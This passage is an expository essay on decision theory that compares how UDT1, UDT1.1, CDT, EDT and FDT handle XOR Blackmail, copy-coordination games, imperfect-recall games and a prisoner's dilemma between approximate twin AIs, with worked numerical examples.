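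Demski admitted that this is a bad way to build an agent. A commenter reversed the example by making smoke-lovers indifferent to being destroyed but terribly sick if they smoke and survive. Smoking is then worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys and −90 to one that survives. A causal agent that gives itself a 0.5 chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and abstains. An evidential agent reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it expects the hunter to destroy it if it smokes and values smoking at 10. The commenter thought the evidential agent was right, while another commenter defended the causal one. Even if nobody can say which rule is better for such robots, the rules lead to different choices, so the equivalence between the two kinds of supposition depends on self-knowledge and does not hold in general.

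### Why Demski gave up the equation

A problem called XOR Blackmail first weakened Demski's confidence. A reliable predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if either you have termites or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying doesn't affect whether you have termites.

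The theorem's framework could not represent this problem. Demski added a note saying he was much less optimistic about the general argument, because the problem seemed to involve a real notion of causality that an evidential agent could not learn by experimenting.

XOR Blackmail does not distinguish between the two readings of UDT, however. Suppose the predictor is perfect, 1% of houses have termites, and each possibility has its own world program. If S pays on receiving the letter, it loses $1,000 in the world without termites and $1,000,000 in the world with them, which averages $10,990. If S refuses, the average loss is $10,000. These figures are the same whether M conditions or intervenes, so UDT1 refuses. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* therefore treats XOR Blackmail as an objection to updating more than to evidential reasoning.

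Demski abandoned the equation after thinking about acts with probability zero. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, published in January 2019, he considers transparent boxes containing $100 and $1,000, with a perfect predictor, Omega. Omega first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent faces two full boxes too. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty. A real agent that knows the rules and sees two full boxes can be certain that it will take only the large one. Taking both has probability zero, and the agent can't change that by deliberately experimenting, because Omega's simulation would include the experiment.

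Intuitively, if the agent took both boxes, it would never have seen the large one full. Demski realized that neither conditioning nor learning from experiments could give the agent this belief. The natural remedy was to make the agent uncertain whether it was the simulation. It could then see a full box without being certain what it would do, or even that the box was really full.

A similar doubt can change what CDT recommends in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent cares only about the real payoff and assigns probability s to being in the simulation that Omega uses to decide whether to fill the box. Taking one box then causes a gain of $1,000,000 with probability s and a loss of $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so it is the better choice whenever s is more than 1/1,001. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer,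 2024) looks for reasonable beliefs of this kind that would make CDT agree with an evidential choice of policy in Newcomb-like problems generally.

Demski drew on earlier results about agents that cannot tell which of several identical situations they are in. Jessica Taylor had shown that CDT can follow the best updateless policy if the agent gives more weight to worlds that contain more instances of its situation. Caspar Oesterheld found a similar result for EDT, using a rule that treats the agent as a random draw from the instances within each world. Demski summed up these results as "CDT=EDT=UDT", but corrected the equation after Dai pointed out that the three differ in how well an agent's instances coordinate.

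Even without that correction, the equation doesn't make the rule of supposition irrelevant. CDT and EDT recommend the same policies only when they are paired with different rules for locating the agent in the world, so the disagreement moves from one part of the theory to another.

Demski hoped that agents could learn the right counterfactuals this way. An agent could simulate itself seeing a full box and note what it did, then observe that the real box was empty on the rounds when it would have taken both boxes. He had no working algorithm for this. He also didn't know how to combine UDT, which needs a fixed prior, with logical induction, in which beliefs keep changing as the agent thinks. He later added a note that he no longer endorsed the post's direction, although he stood by most of its observations and would be excited if somebody made something like it work.

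### Identifying with an algorithm

Garrabrant, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, arranges decision theories in a cube. One axis is whether the agent thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm, another is whether it uses conditionals or causal counterfactuals, and the last is whether it is updateless. The theories discussed so far fit its eight corners roughly as follows:

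| | Physical object | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, updating | EDT | An evidential version of TDT |
| Conditional, updateless | Treutlein and Oesterheld's proposal | UDT, on Dai's account |
| Causal, updating | CDT | TDT |
| Causal, updateless | CDT choosing a policy in advance | FDT, as in the 2017 formula |

Garrabrant thought the first axis was the heart of the FDT paper and that most academic decision theorists had never really considered it. He was less sure about the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals. He partly held that updateless evidential reasoning about one's algorithm is right for an ideal reasoner, but he also suggested that perhaps "the question doesn't really make sense once you identify with your algorithm correctly". He hoped that successors to his own mathematical work on agency would make the question go away.

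Demski thought the first of these views pointed to a fault in existing ideas of rationality. In his view, a theory has the wrong ideal if it is right for ideal agents but disastrous for real agents that imitate them, because ideal rationality should be a sound guide for agents that are part of the world. He expected better concepts to dissolve the paradox, but still considered the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals unsettled.

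In Garrabrant's suggestion, "correctly" has to mean more than thinking of oneself as an algorithm. The agent on the road already does that, yet conditioning and surgery still lead to different choices because the agent is wrong about how S behaves.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that identifying with one's algorithm is a metaphysical claim, which defenders of FDT should state openly. If that is right, the first axis of the cube concerns what an agent is, and people could agree about it while still disagreeing about how to suppose that an algorithm gives a certain output. The post treats this second disagreement as probably unimportant, citing Demski's *CDT=EDT?*, and so relies on an equivalence that Demski later came to doubt. In the comments, Dai attributed part of FDT's prominence over UDT to Yudkowsky's preference for "logical counterfactuals over logical conditionals",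 and said he knew of no strong argument for that preference. Seventeen years after the first post, Dai still distinguished conditioning from counterfactuals, but suggested presenting FDT and UDT as roughly equal.

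## Choosing one output or a whole input-output map

A UDT1 agent supposes only that its program returns Y on the input it has received. In UDT1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, the agent supposes that its program follows a whole input-output map, with an output for every input it might receive. It picks the best map and then looks up the output for its actual input. Dai made the change to fix a coordination failure between copies, but it also affects the dispute about M, because supposing an entire map leaves much less for M to fill in. In many problems, conditioning and substitution then give the same numbers.

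### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai had been describing UDT1 as if it already chose whole maps. *The Absent-Minded Driver* has an example. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember at the second whether there was an earlier one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. In Dai's world program, each call to S comes with a random string as input, so that S can act differently at the two exits. If S drives on for a fraction p of the strings, the average payoff is

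4p(1 − p) + p²

This is largest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Dai therefore had S return "EXIT" for a third of its possible inputs, which means choosing a whole input-output map. But the 2009 rule has S consider only the string it has received, and changing the output for one string among many makes almost no difference to the average unless that output is evidence about the others. Dai later explained that good choices of single outputs were supposed to produce the best map on their own, because UDT1 takes account of logical correlations between the agent's copies.

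Dai then found a case where it doesn't. Omega tells you that you have just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the total payoff is either $20 or $0. The copies run the same program, S, and want the same thing.

To choose an output, copy 1 has to work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2), but neither S(2) = A nor S(2) = B can be right. Suppose it implies that S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies that S(2) = B, so the copies match whatever copy 1 does and get nothing. Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so both letters seem to yield $20 and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

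Some readers replied that the problem is easy to solve. Dai agreed, but was asking whether an agent can solve it "through consideration of logical correlation alone". A person can decide that the copy with the lower number will choose A, but UDT1 has no step at which the agent could adopt such a rule for both copies.

### The revised rule

UDT1.1 adds that step. In McAllister's notation, the designer specifies a set of maps that the program might, for all it knows, be following. M no longer takes an input and an output. It takes a map f and a sequence of histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have those histories if the program followed f. The expected utility of a map is

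EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

The agent finds the map f* for which this is largest and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). In Dai's problem there are four maps:

| Map | Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $20 |
| f4 | B | A | $20 |

The agent is indifferent between f3 and f4, and Dai has it pick f3. The calculation doesn't use the number, so both copies do the same calculation and pick f3. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. The copies have to break the tie in the same way, because if copy 1 picked f3 and copy 2 picked f4, both would return A.

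UDT1 agents can also break ties with a fixed rule, but they are choosing between letters, so "choose A when indifferent" gives both copies the same letter. When agents choose between maps, a fixed rule makes both copies pick the same map, and their letters differ because each tied map assigns a different letter to each number.

Dai called the repair straightforward where every agent has the same source code and preferences, but was much less hopeful about agents that differ. The repair also requires a lot of computation, because with two possible outputs, every additional input doubles the number of maps. An agent that acts five times and receives one of two signals between one act and the next can be in 31 different situations, so it has more than two billion maps to compare. McAllister observes that the agent has to find f* only once if it remembers the answer.

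### The same failure under conditioning

Dai considered only the cases where the outputs certainly match or certainly differ. An agent that conditions can have any degree of belief in between. The calculations in this part apply logical conditioning to Dai's problem using invented numbers, and are not Dai's own.

Write P(AB) for the agent's probability, before it has worked out either output, that S(1) = A and S(2) = B, and likewise for the other three pairs. If M conditions, the copies value their options as follows:

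Copy 1, A: 20 × P(AB) / (P(AA) + P(AB))

Copy 1, B: 20 × P(BA) / (P(BA) + P(BB))

Copy 2, A: 20 × P(BA) / (P(AA) + P(BA))

Copy 2, B: 20 × P(AB) / (P(AB) + P(BB))

If the prior treats the copies alike, so that P(AB) = P(BA), the formulas for the two copies are the same. Both copies therefore rank A and B identically, choose the same letter and get nothing. For example, if P(AA) is 0.1 and each of the other pairs has a probability of 0.3, each copy values A at $15 and B at $10, so both choose A. If A and B have equal value, a fixed rule for breaking ties produces the same result.

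Now suppose the agent treats the two outputs as independent and assigns 90% probability to each of S(1) = A and S(2) = B. Copy 1 values A at $18 and B at $2, and copy 2 values them the other way around. So copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they collect the $20. UDT1 succeeds here without any change to its decision rule.

Independence isn't necessary. If all four pairs have positive probability, copy 1 prefers A when P(AB) × P(BB) is greater than P(BA) × P(AA), and copy 2 prefers B when P(AB) × P(AA) is greater than P(BA) × P(BB). Both hold exactly when

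P(AB) / P(BA) > P(AA) / P(BB) and P(AB) / P(BA) > P(BB) / P(AA)

So if the agent considers the two matching pairs equally likely, the copies succeed as long as it considers AB even slightly more likely than BA. Suppose the probabilities are 0.26 for AB, 0.24 for BA and 0.25 for each matching pair. Copy 1 then values A at about $10.20 and B at about $9.80, while copy 2 values A at about $9.80 and B at about $10.20, so copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they succeed.

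More self-knowledge helped the agent deciding whether to cross the road, but it does not help an agent with a symmetric prior. If this agent works out that its copies will match, P(AB) and P(BA) fall to zero, so it assigns both letters a value of zero and has no reason to prefer either. Its belief is accurate, but so is the belief of the agent that expects AB. Each belief makes itself true, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the agent should have.

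With UDT1.1 none of this matters. Conditional on S following f3, the outputs are A and B and the payoff is $20, whatever the prior says about how likely f3 is, as long as the probability isn't zero. The two rules have a simple relation when M conditions:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_f P(S follows f | S(X) = Y) EU(f)

A UDT1 agent evaluates an output by averaging the values of the maps that contain it, weighting each map by how likely the agent thinks it is given that output. A UDT1.1 agent looks for the best map, which may contain an output with a poor average.

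### McAllister's table and Nesov's objection

McAllister did not think Dai's problem required a new theory. In a 2010 discussion, he pointed out that the definition of UDT1 leaves M open, and produced an M with which a UDT1 agent succeeds. He labelled the four histories E, F, G and H:

| History | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | $0 |
| F | A | B | $20 |
| G | B | A | $20 |
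| H | B | B | $0 |

Under each supposition, his M assigns probability 1 to one history: F if S(1) = A, H if S(1) = B, E if S(2) = A, and F if S(2) = B. Copy 1 therefore compares $20 with $0 and returns A, and copy 2 compares $0 with $20 and returns B.

An uncorrected version of the comment has H instead of E for S(2) = A. This must be a slip, because copy 2 returns B in H under McAllister's labels. The corrected comment and his later derivation both have E. The slip doesn't affect the choice, since E and H are both worth nothing.

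No single distribution that gives all four suppositions positive probability can produce the corrected table by conditioning. One can write any M for a single input as a conditional probability of something, but here the two inputs have to share one prior. If F is certain given S(1) = A, then E has probability zero. But if E is certain given S(2) = A, and that supposition has positive probability, then E must have positive probability too. H leads to the same contradiction. A distribution that gives F probability 1 fits two of the entries and leaves the other two undefined.

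However, the table is the limit of the independent prior as confidence in each output approaches 100%. With 90% confidence in each output, M assigns 0.9 to each of McAllister's four histories under the corresponding supposition, and with 99% confidence it assigns 0.99. A conditioning agent can therefore get arbitrarily close to the table. McAllister justified the table by surgery, arguing that if one changed only copy 1's output to B, copy 2 would still return B and the result would be H. Treating the outputs as independent has the same effect as surgery, because supposing one output then gives no information about the other.

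Nesov replied that this was cheating, because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then written an M that produced that answer. One could use the same method to "prove" that UDT1 makes the worst possible choice in any problem. Nesov took M to be an algorithm that nobody yet understood, which works out its probabilities from the world program and whose results a designer can't fill in by hand.

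McAllister answered with three conditions that don't mention the right answer. M should be certain of one history under each supposition. The agent should get the utility it expects from the output it returns. And M should correctly predict the history that would result from surgery, which changes the program's output on a single input and leaves everything else alone. He worked through the sixteen entries of the table case by case and found that only two tables meet all three conditions. One leads to AB and the other to BA, and both win.

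Together, the conditions require only that each copy make the best response to what the other copy in fact does, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In Dai's game, both equilibria in which neither copy randomizes happen to be optimal. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a game with an equilibrium that is not. One player moves left or right twice and has forgotten the first move when making the second. Going right both times pays 2, going left both times pays 1, and going once each way pays 0. If the player goes left both times, changing either move alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0, so a table leading to left and left meets all three of McAllister's conditions. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would pick out winning tables in general, and he also expected that the surgery condition might rule out every winning table in some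 other problem.

Nesov also objected to the demand for certainty. He argued that M should be unsure which table is right if nothing in the problem settles it, although M might know something that slightly favors one, "perhaps enough to decide the coordination problem". The inequalities for a conditioning agent support this, since a tilt of 0.26 to 0.24 was enough. McAllister was right that some UDT1 agents succeed, including some that condition, but the inequalities also show that such an agent succeeds only because its prior already favors one of the winning pairs over the other. Dai's problem gives it no reason to favor either, and McAllister's proposal doesn't supply one. An agent with a lopsided prior would therefore win by luck, whereas a UDT1.1 agent wins with any prior that leaves all four maps possible.

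### Two games with buttons

cousin_it and another commenter later disagreed about what choosing a map adds. The commenter thought of it as selecting among equilibria. The best map is always an equilibrium between the agent's instances, in the sense that no instance could raise the expected payoff by changing its output alone, but there may be worse equilibria too, and an agent that chooses one output at a time can get stuck in one. cousin_it thought that UDT1.1 instead makes more equilibria reachable, and offered two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2.

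In one game, Alice and Bob each press button 1 or button 2. Each wins $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, one better than the other, but cousin_it held that UDT1 is enough to handle it. Alice and Bob have the same input, so an agent can prove that if every instance with that input presses 2, each player wins $200.

In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. If neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is the only equilibrium, but cousin_it held that UDT1 can't reach it. A player told to press 1 would have to prove that the payoff is $500 if everyone told to press 1 obeys. That doesn't follow, because the other player may have been told to press 2. An agent that supposes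 it follows the whole input-output map "obey every instruction" can prove that this map yields $500.

The commenter couldn't see the difficulty, since obeying is better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. That is correct if M conditions. Suppose the four possible pairs of instructions have equal weight. Let r be the probability that S obeys "press 2" given that it obeys "press 1", and let s be the probability that S obeys "press 2" given that it disobeys "press 1". Then, in dollars per player,

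Obeying "press 1": 175 + 325r

Disobeying "press 1": 175s

Since s can't be more than 1, obeying is better for every prior except one that assigns probability 1 to S obeying exactly one of the instructions, which makes the two options equally good. The same holds for "press 2". A conditioning UDT1 agent therefore wins the $500 without choosing a map. cousin_it was describing agents that rely on proofs, and accepted that the difference "might become more fuzzy" for agents with a mathematical intuition, which nobody had formalized.

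The same thing happens in a variant of Dai's problem that cousin_it used to show that UDT1.1 does more than break ties. In this variant, both copies prefer one of the two mismatched outcomes to the other. cousin_it held that UDT1 still fails because the agent can't prove that either output leads to any particular utility. Suppose AB pays $30 in total and BA pays $20. If each copy gives all four pairs a probability of 0.25 and conditions on its own output, copy 1 values A at $15 and B at $10, while copy 2 values A at $10 and B at $15. Copy 1 therefore chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get $30.

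Each description of UDT1.1 fits some problems. In the game from Tewolde and colleagues, choosing a map can move an agent from a worse equilibrium to a better one. In Dai's original problem, two copies with a symmetric prior both choose A. This isn't an equilibrium, since either could gain by switching, and choosing a map takes them to one. How often UDT1 falls short in either way depends on M, so the disagreement about UDT1.1 is partly a disagreement about M.

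### Dai's ranking

Dai compared UDT1 with ordinary EDT and CDT on this kind of coordination in the comments under *CDT=EDT=UDT*. EDT and CDT agents update on what they observe, so when several instances of an agent observe the same thing, the agent needs a rule for how likely it is to be each instance. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the agent leaves the probability of each possible history unchanged and divides it equally among its instances in that history. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it first multiplies the probability of each history by the number of its instances in that history and rescales the results to sum to 1.

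Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. There is therefore one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails. With SSA, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to tails and 1/4 to being the simulation. With SIA, those probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

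Oesterheld paired EDT with SSA. In the driver problem, the agent supposes that it drives on with probability p, and assumes that it does so at both exits. A history in which the driver reaches both exits contains two instances, and each gets half of that history's probability. When the agent adds up utilities over every place it might be, the two halves add back to the full probability, so the result is the same average payoff that UDT uses. Dai remarked that dividing the probabilities and then adding them back was a null operation. Oesterheld agreed that it made no mathematical difference and said its only purpose was to give EDT the beliefs about location that people expect it to have.

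CDT with SIA does worse when the payoffs are changed, as Dai did, so that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should always drive on. Suppose, however, that the driver's policy is always to leave. The driver is then certain to be at the first exit. Driving on now would not change what the driver does at the second exit, which is to leave and get 0. So the CDT agent leaves and gets 1, and its policy is stable. An EDT agent expects that if it drives on now, it will do so at both exits, so it drives on and gets 2.

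Dai therefore ranked UDT1 above EDT with SSA, and EDT with SSA above CDT with SIA. CDT with SIA can't reliably coordinate instances that make the same observation. EDT with SSA can, but it can't coordinate instances that make different observations. UDT1 can "probably" do that in some cases, though other cases seem to require UDT1.1.

Later work in game theory supports the lower part of the ranking. *Imperfect-Recall Games* studies players who forget. Its approach, as *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes it, treats such a player as a team, with a separate agent for each set of situations the player can't tell apart. Tewolde and colleagues define an EDT equilibrium as a strategy that no team member would want to change, where a change applies every time the player faces that member's set of situations. In a CDT equilibrium, a change applies on only one occasion. Every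 optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement always holds in reverse. If a player has only one such set of situations, every EDT equilibrium is optimal, so an agent with a single input gains nothing from choosing a map.

EDT in this sense is weaker than UDT1 with a conditioning module. When a team member considers a change, it holds the rest of the strategy fixed, so it can't treat its act as evidence about what the player does in other situations. Left and left is therefore an EDT equilibrium even if the player's two moves are strongly correlated, and it would still be an equilibrium if the payoff for right and right were raised from 2 to a million. Dai had noticed the same restriction in Oesterheld's formula and suggested that removing it, along with the update on the observation, would give something close to UDT1. Oesterheld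 saw no good way for EDT to coordinate across observations, because an agent may prefer different policies after different observations.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents without this restriction. Such an agent models possible universes, including itself, as programs, and is unsure which universe it is in and which policy it is running. It conditions on a single act, which is evidence about its policy and therefore about its copies. The paper proposes this as a way to get FDT's cooperation between copies without logical counterfactuals. It works when the copies should do the same thing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Dai's problem they should do different things, and the agent's uncertainty about its policy doesn't help if that uncertainty is symmetric between the two numbers.

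### When conditioning and substitution agree

Choosing whole maps removes much of the dispute about M. Suppose a world program depends on S only by running it. Once the agent supposes that S follows f, it knows the result of every call to S and can run the rest of the program to find the history. Substituting f for S gives that history. Conditioning on "S follows f" also gives it, with probability 1, as long as f has positive probability and the agent has done the calculation.

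With single outputs, the two methods can disagree even in such a world. Take the game in which right twice pays 2 and left twice pays 1, and give the two moves different inputs. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.18 to right and right, 0.78 to left and left, and 0.02 to each mixed pair. It expects to go left, but it also expects its two moves to match. On the input for the first move, it gets these values:

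| | Conditioning | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1: right on this input | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| UDT1: left on this input | 0.975 | 0.8 |
| UDT1.1: right on both inputs | 2 | 2 |
| UDT1.1: left on both inputs | 1 | 1 |

With UDT1, substitution changes one output and leaves the other's probabilities unchanged, so the agent goes left. Conditioning treats going right as strong evidence that the other move is also to the right, so the agent goes right. UDT1.1 chooses the whole input-output map, so there is no other output to form beliefs about, and the agent goes right under both methods.

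Supposing a whole input-output map also answers Schwarz's question about what a function would have returned in other problems if it had returned something else in one, because the map includes an answer for every problem. The question arises because the 2017 formula varies one output at a time, as UDT1 does. cousin_it found it mystifying that the formula still did this so long after Dai's repair.

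A program may also contain facts that the map doesn't settle. They might be digits of π that the agent hasn't worked out, or forecasts by a program that analyzes S without running it. Write K for all of these together and h(f, K) for the histories that result from f and K. Then

Conditioning: EU(f) = Σ_K P(K | S follows f) U(h(f, K))

Substitution: EU(f) = Σ_K P(K) U(h(f, K))

The values can differ only if supposing f changes the probability of K. In other words, the agent's beliefs must correlate S with something in the world that doesn't run S. Fair coin tosses don't count, because the agent puts each result in a separate world program with a fixed weight.

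Both of the earlier problems where the two methods disagree are of this kind, and UDT1.1 doesn't change the results. On the road where a distant digit of π controls the traffic, a map whose output is to cross is still worth 8.9 to an agent that conditions and −45 to one that substitutes. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that trusts Omega_Predict to analyze S reliably without calling it still pays if it conditions and refuses if it only replaces calls to S.

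## Programs that are similar but not identical

Another agent can be correlated with S without running S, just as a distant digit of π can. Two companies might each build an AI on the same decision theory but write different code. What one AI does is then good evidence of what the other will do, although neither runs the other's program. Choosing a whole input-output map for S doesn't remove the difference between conditioning and surgery, because the map covers only S and not the other program. In a prisoner's dilemma, such an AI can therefore cooperate if it uses conditioning and defect if it uses surgery.

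Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, used this case to argue that updateless theories should condition. Kollin writes UDT1.1 in two ways, as updateless causal decision theory (UCDT) and updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT):

UCDT1.1(s) = argmax_π Σ_o U(o) P(⌜UCDT1.1(s) = π⌝ □→ o)

UEDT1.1(s) = argmax_π Σ_o U(o) P(o | ⌜UEDT1.1(s) = π⌝)

Here s is the agent's situation, π is a policy and o is an outcome. The corner marks show that the equation inside them is a sentence the agent reasons about. The causal formula has the same arrow as Yudkowsky's rule for TDT, and Kollin interprets it as surgery on a graph, as in the formula for FDT. The evidential formula applies Dai's logical conditioning to a policy. Kollin calls the causal version the standard formulation of UDT.

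### One node or two

If the two players are exact copies, both versions cooperate. The graph has one node for what UDT returns, with arrows to both players' acts, so setting the node to "cooperate" changes both acts. Kollin interprets this node as an enormous table listing what UDT returns in every situation.

No real agent can work out the whole table. An agent might estimate expected utilities by random sampling, or use rules of thumb for plans that are too complicated to solve. Two agents will probably take different shortcuts, so their tables will differ somewhere, which makes them different logical statements. Kollin therefore gives each approximation its own node and draws an arrow to it from a node for ideal UDT. Kollin admits having no great argument for these arrows, but finds it natural to think of an approximation as the ideal theory modified in some way, such as by adding random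 noise.

Surgery on one approximation cuts the arrow from ideal UDT to that approximation, so it does not affect the other one. Conditioning keeps the arrow, so my approximation returning "cooperate" is some evidence that ideal UDT recommends cooperating, and therefore some evidence that the other agent's approximation also returns "cooperate".

Numbers make the difference plain. Let each player get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and let a player who defects alone get 4 and leave the other with 0. Suppose the other agent matches your choice with probability p, whichever choice you make. An agent that conditions gets these values:

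Cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Defect: 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Cooperating is better when p is more than 2/3. At p = 0.9, for instance, it is worth 2.7, against 1.3 for defecting.

An agent that uses surgery on its own node needs only the probability c that the other agent cooperates, which is the same whatever it does itself:

Cooperate: 3c

Defect: 4c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 3c

Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of c, whether the agents match 60% of the time or 99.9% of the time. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, while two that condition, and rightly believe that p is high, can get 3 each.

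The causal agent can reply that the two programs might turn out to be the same approximation. Let s now be the probability of that, and suppose that otherwise the other agent cooperates with probability c. Then cooperating is worth 3s + 3c(1 − s) and defecting is worth s + (1 + 3c)(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is more than 1/3. Kollin accepts the reply in principle but thinks s will be far too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and any difference separates the nodes.

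Demski's betting argument is another argument against the causal agent. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he concludes from it that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, although Troll Bridge still worries him. The surgical agent violates this badly when it considers cooperating. But the argument has little force here, because if the agent defects 99% of the time and p is 0.9, a bookmaker can exploit the gap of about 2.4 between the two expectations only in the 1% of cases when the agent cooperates.

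### What counts as the same program

Kollin's argument depends heavily on the step from "different code" to "different nodes". A reader of the post objected that it takes "some supposed rules of logical nodes a little too seriously". On this view, people add such nodes to a causal model because they want a practical model of what happens when they decide. The exact history of an agent's software doesn't determine where the nodes go, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. An agent could therefore draw one node for two programs whose differences don't matter to the choice.

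Sometimes a proof can justify treating the programs alike. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives an example in which the twins sit in rooms of different colors. The agent assumes that FDT cooperates in its own situation and considers the record of that computation. Swapping the words "red" and "blue" throughout gives another valid record, so FDT must also cooperate in the twin's room. If the twin's program is a translation into another language, the agent can prove that translation doesn't change behavior. It can thus establish that both will cooperate or both will defect. This approach only works when the differences provably don't affect the output, so it doesn't cover two agents that drew different random samples.

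Nate Soares makes a broader case for shared nodes in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to an essay by Carlsmith. Soares argues that cooperation requires another copy only of your decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind". His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing and would have done better to hunt a hare. If he and Carlsmith played one, Soares says, each would recognize the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. They couldn't coordinate in the same way on drawing identical pictures to make a child laugh, because each drawing would depend on much more of the mind of the person who drew it.

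Dai's 2009 post also allowed for this, since one of the logical relationships it describes is between S and a program that agrees with S on only some inputs. If the stag hunt calculation has its own node, surgery on that node changes what both players do.

Kollin considers a similar objection, in which both agents follow ideal UDT exactly on easy problems and approximate it on hard ones. Kollin replies that the agents would have to divide the problems at exactly the same point. If one agent's list of easy problems contained a single extra case, the two lists would correspond to different logical statements, and the agents would again have separate nodes.

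This reply isn't convincing by itself, because one can give every problem its own node, which makes disagreements about other problems irrelevant. Kollin anticipates this but doubts that agents can always divide the possibilities so finely, especially if the possibilities form a continuum. Kollin's stronger point is that important real decisions are messy, so agents will almost never carry out the ideal calculation exactly. Giving a messy problem its own node doesn't make two rough calculations of its answer the same calculation.

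The agents might cooperate if they did surgery on the ideal theory's node instead of on their own, but an agent chooses what its own approximation returns, not what ideal UDT returns. For example, if each agent independently follows the ideal recommendation with probability 0.9, setting the ideal node to "cooperate" is worth 2.8 and setting it to "defect" is worth 1.2. Kollin discusses a version of this proposal in which each agent imagines that it is implementing the ideal theory, and argues that both agents would defect. Each knows that the other is also imagining this and will therefore cooperate, so each concludes that it can safely defect.

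The critics are right that the code alone doesn't determine the graph, but they then need a rule for when two similar calculations should share a node. If the rule is to share a node whenever the outputs are strongly correlated, an agent following the counterfactual theory will cooperate with near-twins because the theory relies on the same evidence as conditioning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has an FDT agent cooperate with another that runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm. As Kollin complains, the paper doesn't explain why a close approximation is enough.

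Differences in the players' roles cause a separate problem, which can be solved by choosing a policy. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent varies only what FDT recommends to agents with exactly its own priors, graph and observations, so it does not control a twin that has seen something different. Players that are exact copies can choose the policy "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2", which covers both roles. Kollin's formulas already choose policies, but two approximators still have separate nodes.

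### Predictors that study the agent

Kollin's argument applies to programs that resemble each other because they have a common source, but not in the same way to a predictor that examines the agent. In Newcomb's problem, Omega might be a good psychologist who knows how agents of this general type behave. If she works out her own approximation of UCDT, her forecast and the agent's choice are on separate branches of the graph, and surgery on the choice doesn't affect the forecast. Kollin thinks UCDT might then take both boxes. If Omega runs a perfect simulation of the agent, UCDT takes only one.

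Omega could also imperfectly model the agent's own approximation. Her forecast then depends, with some noise, on what the agent's program returns, and Kollin agrees that there is a good case for one-boxing. The same holds for a near-twin that copies the agent's output correctly with probability p. Surgery on the agent's output gives 3p for cooperating and 4 − 3p for defecting, just as conditioning does. Imperfection alone therefore doesn't separate the two readings, but they disagree when the similarity comes from a common source and neither program depends on the other.

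Soares has an argument that seems to make even this distinction unnecessary. He says one can split any decision problem into the case where the predictor is accurate and the case where it isn't. He argues that causal, evidential and logical decision theories agree on how to combine the cases, so anyone who disagrees with the logical theorists must disagree with them about a perfect predictor. Soares says he has jotted down what looks like a proof but hasn't checked it by machine.

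His method splits the near-twin problem into two cases. If the twin matches you, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. If it doesn't, cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 4. Weighting the cases by p and 1 − p gives the same values as conditioning. But this assumes that whether the twin matches you stays fixed while your choice varies. On Kollin's graph, the twin's act stays fixed instead, so if the twin is going to cooperate and you switch from cooperating to defecting, a match becomes a mismatch. Splitting the cases this way is therefore not a reply to Kollin unless one first shows that the graph should hold the match fixed.

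### How strong the correlation is

An agent that conditions also has to be right about the correlation. If it believes p is 0.9 when p is 0.5, it will cooperate and get 1.5 on average, instead of the 2.5 it would get by defecting.

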